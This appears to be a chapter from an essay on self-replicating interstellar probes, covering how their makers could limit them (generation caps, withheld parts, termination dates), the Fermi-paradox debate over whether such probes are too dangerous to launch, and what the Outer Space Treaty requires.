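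A territory rule also doesn't limit what a factory does inside its territory. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which a war has left people unable to tell their automatic factories that it is over and that they want control back. Each factory keeps to its own area, but a character explains that "the network itself is unbounded", and together the factories go on using up the planet's raw materials.

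### Sending probes that can't reproduce

Another way to reduce the number of factories is to explore most stars with probes that can't build them. Barlow thinks that after the first million or so star systems, people would understand planets well enough to be more selective. Each branch node would then send out about 10 full probes to found new factories. It would send reduced probes to the other stars in its area. These carry the exploring robots but not the slow assembler that builds a factory, and they would eventually run out of fuel. If one found something interesting, such as life, a full probe could follow.

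Barlow estimates that this would reduce the number of full replications from roughly 400 billion to 400 million. If one replication in 10 billion produced a runaway (an invented figure), the expected number of runaways would fall from 40 to 0.04. Probes would still visit every star, so exploration would hardly suffer.

Barlow's plan does little to reduce the number of factories that could most easily send something home, because the first million systems would all have factories and would mostly be the ones nearest the makers, within about 400 light-years. Makers who worried about this could use reduced probes near home from the beginning, though they would learn less from the first systems they explored.

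A reduced probe could still become dangerous if its parent gave it an assembler by mistake, or if its robots salvaged one from an abandoned factory. Sending only probes that can't reproduce would avoid abandoned self-replicating factories, but exploration would be slow. Barlow cites a 2007 estimate by Bjørk that such probes would take around 100 million years to explore the galaxy, even at 10 per cent of the speed of light. Barlow's self-replicating probes would take about 10 million years at 1 per cent of the speed of light.

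### Withholding essential parts

Freitas and Merkle use "vitamin" for a part that a self-replicating machine can't make and must get from outside. Ellery and Eiben would similarly control machines on the Moon by making them depend on outside supplies of essential materials. Sodium and chlorine are scarce there, so Earth would supply them as salt. Without it, the machines couldn't make silicone plastics, clear glass or some of the magnets in their motors. A central store at the lunar south pole would supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material. Without these elements, the machines couldn't make tool steel, other magnets or the electron-emitting parts of their vacuum tubes. People could stop reproduction by cutting off either supply.

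Ellery and Eiben say these measures are specific to their lunar machine, and that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars. For interstellar probes, Ellery keeps error correction as a safeguard but rules out cutting off central supplies. He doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is distance. The makers couldn't deliver salt to thousands of stars, and the machines would control any store at the destination. Error correction travels with the probe, so it doesn't depend on deliveries.

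The makers could, however, send the first probes with a fixed stock of essential parts that the machines could divide among their copies but not make. If the first 50 probes each carried enough parts for 1,000 factories, there could never be more than 50,000 factories, regardless of the number of generations or what happened to the software. At one factory per star, they would reach about 150 light-years from home.

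Exploring the whole galaxy this way would take a far larger stock. If every factory needed one kilogram of these parts, 400 billion factories would need 400 million tonnes. With Barlow's reduced probes, the stock would be about 400,000 tonnes, still nearly a thousand times the mass of Freitas's factory seed.

Factories could be designed to depend on a supplied part that they can't make themselves. Chips are an obvious choice, but the limit would fail if a factory found a way to make them or a substitute, which might be Ellery's vacuum tubes. Supplying more spares would keep factories running longer, but a runaway factory could use them to build more probes.

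### Keeping the instructions off the machine

The makers could also design machines that copy themselves without containing their own design. In what Freitas and Merkle call a "broadcast architecture", an outside source sends the machine instructions one step at a time, and the machine stops when the signal stops. Ribosomes work similarly, making proteins according to chemical messages from the cell's nucleus. Freitas and Merkle mention an experiment in which blocking one kind of message reduced production of a protein by 98 per cent. They consider such a system "inherently safe" because people can separate the machine from the instructions it needs.

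Step-by-step control would be far too slow at interstellar distances. Each exchange with Proxima Centauri would take 8.4 years, so a factory that needed a million steps would take 8.4 million years to build.

The makers could instead send the whole design in one transmission, which would take about 32 years for 10¹² bits at 1,000 bits per second. But the factory would have to store the design while it worked, and could then reuse it without permission. Sending only one essential part for each approved probe would have the same weakness.

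A broadcast architecture makes more sense within a single factory. A central computer could hold the design and send instructions to the robots, so that no robot could reproduce on its own. This would work without contact with the makers and would greatly reduce the danger of robots evolving inside the factory, though physical defects could still pass from one robot to the next. But the factory as a whole would still have the design and could launch complete probes. If the central computer failed, every robot would stop, including those that might have repaired it.

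The Foresight Guidelines say that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. In a laboratory, researchers can follow this rule by withholding parts or instructions that the replicator needs. An interstellar probe can't follow the rule, because it has to replicate in a natural environment to do its job.

### What a factory can do without copying itself

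A factory that has reached its copying limit still has its mines, power plant and robots, and can use them to build more mining machines, enlarge a settlement or make weapons. The settlement machines in the earlier example covered an area almost as large as the Earth's surface without launching any probes. In the 1980 analyses that Freitas and Merkle describe, the machines are supposed to switch to making other things once they stop copying themselves, so a copying limit could leave a factory with more capacity for everything else.

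The Foresight Guidelines also suggest giving devices a termination date, which could stop all production. For example, a factory might shut down 2,000 years after its probe arrived, whether or not it was still in contact with its makers. Barlow's factories would have time to launch probes before then, so the daughter probes would have to inherit the termination date, as they would the requirement for permission to continue. Settlement machines might also shut down too soon if colonists arrived late.

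The table compares the limits, including error correction.

| Limit | What it stops | Needs contact with the makers? | What could defeat it | Cost to exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation limit | Copying beyond a set number of generations | No | A stuck counter or a rebuilt tail | Limits how far the probes can go |
| Cap on daughters | One factory launching too many probes | No | A lost count, or replacing daughters that are only silent | The lineage may die out if too many daughters fail |
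| One factory per territory | More factories than territories | No, but factories need to know about one another | Silent factories, lost records or rival missions | Small, though some areas may go unexplored |
| Mostly non-reproducing probes | Most of the copying that could go wrong | No | An assembler included by mistake or salvaged | Small, but interesting systems need a second flight |
| Fixed stock of essential parts | More factories than the stock can supply | No | A local substitute | Limits range and adds mass |
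| Essential parts supplied from home | Copying after deliveries stop | Yes | A local source or substitute | Makes distant exploration impractical |
| Design sent from home | Copying without a new transmission | Yes | A saved copy of the design | Delays copying, and exploration ends if contact is lost |
| Design kept in the factory's central computer | Robots reproducing on their own | No | A fault in the central computer, or physical defects | Small, but one failure can stop the factory |
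| Error correction | Copies with altered instructions | No | Design mistakes, shared faults or physical defects | Extra memory and checking |
| Termination date | All production after that date | No | A broken or reset clock | Ends long projects, including settlements awaiting colonists |

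## Should such probes be launched at all?

The debate about launching self-replicating probes grew out of a debate about whether aliens exist. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart argued that there are no other civilisations in our galaxy, because they would have reached us by now. He was apparently the first to publish this argument, according to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016). Hart mentioned robots in only one sentence, as possible crews for ships carrying frozen embryos. Frank Tipler made the argument with self-replicating machines about as intelligent as people instead of living colonists. He stated his conclusion in the title of a comment in Physics Today, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (Tipler, 1981).

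According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), Tipler thought the probes were so logical and economical that any advanced civilisation would adopt them. He also thought they would have had plenty of time to get here. In an example he gave to The Independent, probes fly at 90 per cent of the speed of light, reach the next star in about five years and take a century to copy themselves. They explore the Milky Way in about 3 million years. The galaxy is around 10 billion years old, so they could have done this more than 3,000 times. Tipler was still making the argument in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), where he called it "an undeniable fact" that "they aren't here."

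Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 that the probes would be too dangerous to build. If their numbers grew exponentially, a single probe and its descendants could convert the galaxy's entire mass into probes within 2 million years. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes that this assumes much faster replication than Tipler did. Barlow's slow probes would have advanced only about 18,000 light-years in that time. But a civilisation deciding whether to launch would have little reason to feel safer because the process might take 10 million years instead.

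Sagan and Newman concluded that any species intelligent enough to build such probes would recognise the danger and refuse to build them. Benford and other readers of Physics Today had already raised similar fears in 1982. Science Frontiers reports that one reader described humans as a self-reproducing, energy-hungry machine that had invaded the Earth.

Both sides start from the fact that nobody has found an alien probe. Tipler assumes that any civilisation able to build probes would launch them, and concludes that no such civilisation exists. Sagan and Newman think there may be many civilisations, all too careful to launch probes.

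### Could every civilisation refuse?

Sagan and Newman's explanation requires every civilisation to refuse to launch, because the probes from one launch could fill the galaxy. Suppose 10,000 civilisations have arisen and each decides independently. There is an even chance that all of them refuse only if each has about a one in 14,400 chance of launching. According to Wiley, published estimates of the total number of civilisations rarely fall below 10,000.

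Wiley also calculates how many probes should be in our solar system:

probes here = N × f × n × G.

N is the number of societies that have ever arisen, including colonies, and f is the fraction that launch probes. Each of those launches n missions, and each mission reaches a fraction G of the galaxy. Wiley's lowest figures give

100,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 100 probes,

and his highest give 100 billion. He calls this result absurd, and thinks it shows how hard the absence of probes is to explain. If abstention is the explanation, f has to be tiny. Even with his lowest values for the other three numbers, fewer than one society in 1,000 could launch if we should expect less than one probe here.

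Duncan Forgan argues in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* that a civilisation isn't a single decision-maker. Once its technology is advanced enough, a few individuals could build an illegal probe, whatever their government had agreed to. As an invented example, if 20 groups could launch probes and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of ignoring a ban, the chance of at least one launch would be 64 per cent. A reader of Centauri Dreams made the same point with nuclear weapons, which people built even though using them could destroy civilisation.

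A ban might be easier to enforce if the probes were large. Freitas's 10.7-million-tonne probe would be hard to build in secret. A probe closer in size to Borgue and Hein's 70-kilogram machine would be much easier to hide, although their design couldn't reach another star.

Ellery thinks the probes are so useful that at least some civilisations would launch them. They could scout for later migrants, claim new systems before rivals did and insure a species against disaster at home, for little initial investment. Stars in the part of the galaxy best suited to life are on average 1.8 billion years older than the Sun, so some species would also have had to leave an ageing star. Ellery sees only one reason not to launch, indifference to new information, and says it would have to apply to every civilisation.

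Danger is a second reason not to launch such probes, and it is the one Sagan and Newman gave. Ellery dismisses it because he believes error correction would keep the machines from changing. A civilisation might reasonably disagree, since error correction does not fix outdated orders or mistakes in the original design. The economic case for launching them is also weaker than he suggests. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) asked what return anyone would get on a one-way probe. At Barlow's speeds, the people who paid for it would die long before it reached even the nearest star.

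A civilisation that refuses to launch self-replicating probes avoids the danger from its own probes, whatever others do. Abstention is therefore much better as advice than as an explanation for the absence of alien probes, which would fail if even one civilisation launched them. Refusing means giving up the benefits, but even if others launch, it removes what is probably the greater danger. A civilisation's own first factories would probably be much closer to home than alien ones, and they might store detailed information about its members' bodies and technology.

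### What does the absence of alien probes show?

If alien civilisations had already launched self-replicating probes, their experience would be the best evidence about the risk. Our only evidence is that we have seen no such probes, and there are at least six possible explanations for that.

| Explanation | Why we see no probes | What it would mean for makers |
|---|---|---|
| No builders | Nobody within reach ever made one | There are no cases to learn from |
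| Abstention | Everyone refused to launch | Others feared the danger, rightly or wrongly |
| Breakdown | Probes fail before they get here | Makers could still be in danger near home |
| Restrained machines | Probes spread quietly and under control | Control can work |
| Hostile probes | Machines destroy civilisations that others might have noticed | The danger is severe |
| Incomplete searches | Probes are here, but nobody has found them | Unknown until someone examines one |

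Kowald favours the explanation that the probes break down, which would leave each civilisation surrounded by only a small sphere of them. We might see nothing unusual from Earth, even if some of those civilisations were in danger from their own probes.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers civilisations whose artificial intelligence can maintain and extend industry beyond the home planet with little biological help. He expects them to replicate their machines slowly, in ways they can audit, because a strategic AI would see uncontrolled replication as a major risk. His example is a 10-kilogram probe that travels at 1 per cent of the speed of light, which requires about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. By launching one a year for 10,000 years, a civilisation could send a probe to every star system within about 100 light-years. If each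 successful probe made two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

Ivliev calls the machines' growth bounded, but their number would keep multiplying even if each made only two or three copies. The limit would have to come from the makers' ability to shut down each machine, which Ivliev assumes they keep but which they would lose if they lost contact.

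He thinks at least some civilisations that could expand this way would do so, and that their probes should have reached our neighbourhood. Because nobody has found any, he concludes that old, stable civilisations with this ability probably never arose within reach of us, rather than that quiet machines are all around us. This is close to Tipler's conclusion, but it is harder to support if the machines are quiet, since we could easily have missed them.

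The searches are still far from complete. Ellery reports that the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon in enough detail to show features half a metre across, and nobody has found an alien object there, but lava caves remain unexplored. Finding human-sized objects on the 10,000 or so candidate carbon-rich asteroids would require images at 10 centimetres per pixel. Ellery thinks a self-replicating machine would be too big to hide easily, and suggests looking for traces of old mining. Forgan accepts that a probe could be in the outer solar system, but says the number of possible hiding places keeps shrinking. A factory that shut down long ago would be especially hard to find because it would give off no radio signals or waste heat.

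In 1983 Freitas argued that observations could rule out only civilisations with rapacious, highly visible technology, and that millions of others might exist without our being able to see or recognise them. His point also applies to dangerous probes, because a lineage of probes that consumed whole star systems would be much easier to notice than one that destroyed its makers and then stopped.

### The Berserker hypothesis

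The Berserker hypothesis, named after the machines that destroy life in Fred Saberhagen's novels, proposes that we see no other civilisations because self-replicating probes have killed them. The astronomer David Brin pointed out in his 1983 paper "The Great Silence" that this only had to happen once to determine conditions throughout the galaxy, and that the victims might all have died soon after discovering radio. The machines needn't have been built as weapons, since they could descend from explorers that had changed.

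People have used radio for more than a century without being attacked, but a hostile machine that detects our signals might not have had time to reach us. Suppose a machine 10 light-years away sets off at 10 per cent of the speed of light as soon as our first detectable signal reaches it. The signal takes 10 years to get there and the machine takes 100 years to get here, so it arrives 110 years after the signal was sent. From 100 light-years away, it would arrive after 1,100 years.

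Our survival is stronger evidence against machines that leave a copy at every star than against a sparse network of listening machines, because a machine of the first kind would already be here. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that even slowly replicating Berserkers would very probably have reached and destroyed us by now.

### Only survivors can look for evidence

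Another problem with using our own survival as evidence is that a species whose star system had been consumed couldn't report it. Suppose runaway machines have consumed 990 of 1,000 inhabited systems. Astronomers in the other ten find their system intact. If the machines had consumed none, astronomers in all 1,000 would find the same. Astronomers can therefore learn very little from their own system's survival about how often such disasters happen. They could learn more by looking at other stars, where machines might have left visible traces without killing the observers.

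Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the problem to other galaxies. In his model, a galaxy becomes "infected" when something spreads through it and prevents observers like us from arising there. This could be self-replicating probes, but the model doesn't depend on any particular machine. Once infected, a galaxy stays infected, and the infection spreads outward at a constant speed as the universe expands. The infected fraction is

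f = 1 − e^(−X),

where X is the average number of separate infections that would have started in or reached a galaxy by now.

Kipping first assumes that infections spread at 10 per cent of the speed of light and could not begin until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. The oldest rocky planets he considers formed 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and he adds 4.5 billion years, the age of Earth. Under these assumptions, half the universe is infected today if one galaxy in 240,000 has ever started an infection. One galaxy in a million is enough if infections could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and one in a billion if they also spread at nearly the speed of light.

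Half the galaxies are infected when X is about 0.69, and 99.9 per cent are infected when X is about 6.9. Since X is proportional to the rate at which infections start, a tenfold increase in that rate is enough to go from half the galaxies being infected to almost all of them.

These results apply only to machines that are both aggressive and extremely durable. A probe travelling at 10 per cent of the speed of light would take 25 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light-years away. That is 2,500 times as long as one of Barlow's full-length hops. Kowald's probes would die out on the way, but infections in Kipping's model never do. A probe that surveyed a planet and left its inhabitants alone wouldn't count as an infection. Kipping kept the model simple so that readers could see what drives the result.

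He then asks what our own existence implies, using two rules for reasoning about observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should treat ourselves as randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. All of these observers live in uninfected regions, so finding ourselves in one is hardly evidence for any particular infected fraction, provided some observers survive.

The self-indication assumption gives more weight to a hypothesis if it predicts more observers. Let λ be the rate at which infections start, and suppose that civilisations like ours are more common in proportion to it. The number of observers alive today is then proportional to

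λe^(−kλ),

where k depends on how fast infections spread and when they began. A higher λ means that more civilisations arise, but also that infections leave less room for them. The number of observers is greatest when kλ = 1, which makes the infected fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

Under the first rule, we can therefore infer almost nothing about the infected fraction from our existence, while the second rule favours a mostly infected universe. Kipping calls the second calculation heuristic and acknowledges there is no definitive theory of how to reason about observers.

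Even if everyone agreed on λ, makers wouldn't know how often probes go wrong, because λ combines how often civilisations arise, how often they launch probes and how often the result is an aggressive infection. A rate of one infection per million galaxies could mean that one civilisation per million galaxies launches probes and they always cause an infection, or that one civilisation in every galaxy does and only one in a million causes an infection. The risk from launching differs by a factor of a million between these cases, but both would produce the same silence.

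The absence of visible probes is some evidence against runaway probes that consume everything near us, but we cannot tell from it how often probes endanger the species that built them. An abandoned factory could kill everyone in its makers' home system without spreading further, and astronomers elsewhere might never know.

### What does space law require?

Humans would have to decide whether to launch such probes without knowing how other civilisations had fared, but they would have some legal duties, mainly under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI makes governments responsible for their countries' activities in space, including those of private companies. A government must authorise a company's activities there and keep them under "continuing supervision."

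Article VII makes a country liable if an object it launches damages another country that has joined the treaty, or that country's people. A country that pays for the launch or provides the territory or launch site is also liable. Under Article VIII, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, even on another world. None of these articles has an exception for very old or very distant objects.

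A government can still have these duties after it loses the ability to carry them out. NASA lacked the equipment to command ISEE-3 for about 15 years but still owned the spacecraft. Similarly, after Moravec's robot company went bankrupt, its government would still be responsible for the robots.

A probe meant to outlive contact fits this arrangement badly. A company that wanted to launch one would be asking its government to authorise something that the government would eventually be unable to supervise. Lawyers might argue that supervision has to continue only while it is practical, or that a factory that stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue is still under a kind of supervision. Neither argument has had a real test, because nobody has built such a probe. The second is more convincing, because it would be hard to say that anyone was supervising a factory that kept working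 after contact ended.

Liability becomes uncertain with the first daughter probe. A factory at another star would build it from local rock and launch it from outside any country's territory, since the treaty forbids national claims to celestial bodies. Article VIII's provision on ownership mentions objects constructed on celestial bodies, so the original owner might have a claim to the factory. However, Article VII covers damage from objects that a country launches, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes objects its machines build and launch.

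The treaty also protects only some of the possible victims. Article VII doesn't cover damage to the launching country's own citizens, and it gives no rights to intelligent beings elsewhere. Even a victim with a good claim might have nobody to bring it against, because anything a factory sent home might arrive thousands of years after the launch, when the country responsible may no longer exist. A country can also withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice. If the machines had destroyed the responsible country's economy, it could pay little compensation.

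### Deciding a probe's conduct before launch

Michaud argues that a probe's makers should work out the ethics of a mission before it leaves. For decades, writers on alien contact mostly assumed that the aliens would come to us, but if we send probes to other stars, we may be the powerful strangers. Inhabitants who saw one arrive might think it was the first of many, and wouldn't know what we wanted. Michaud says ordinary practical ethics requires us to try to anticipate such effects.

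A probe's instructions have to be decided before it finds something, because it may have to act years before new ones arrive. Michaud suggests building on the rules that space agencies already use to avoid contaminating other worlds. An interstellar probe might be told not to land on a planet that could have life, or even enter its atmosphere. He also mentions earlier advice from Stephen Dole and Isaac Asimov, who wanted explorers to study an alien society for a long time before deciding whether to make contact or leave unseen.

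One reader objected that strict non-interference would prevent valuable research, since scientists would want to explore a living world. The probes' makers could allow limited research contact, but they would have to decide in advance how much contact to allow and who or what would judge whether it was safe.

Rules like these also depend on recognising life. Michaud points out that a probe can carry only a limited set of instruments, which its designers will choose according to what they currently believe about life. It might miss unfamiliar organisms, or a society that doesn't use radio or pollute its air. If it then mistakenly reported that the planet was lifeless, colonists might settle there. The mistake could be even worse with settlement machines, which might start building before anyone at home had read the report.

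Michaud's final warning to designers is "Above all, do not give those machines the ability to reproduce themselves." Sagan and Newman were mainly concerned about what the machines might become, but reproduction also multiplies the effects of mistakes in the original design. If a design fails to recognise life on one inhabited planet in 100, a single probe that visits one inhabited planet will probably do no harm. If its descendants visit 10,000 inhabited planets, they will treat about 100 of them as empty.
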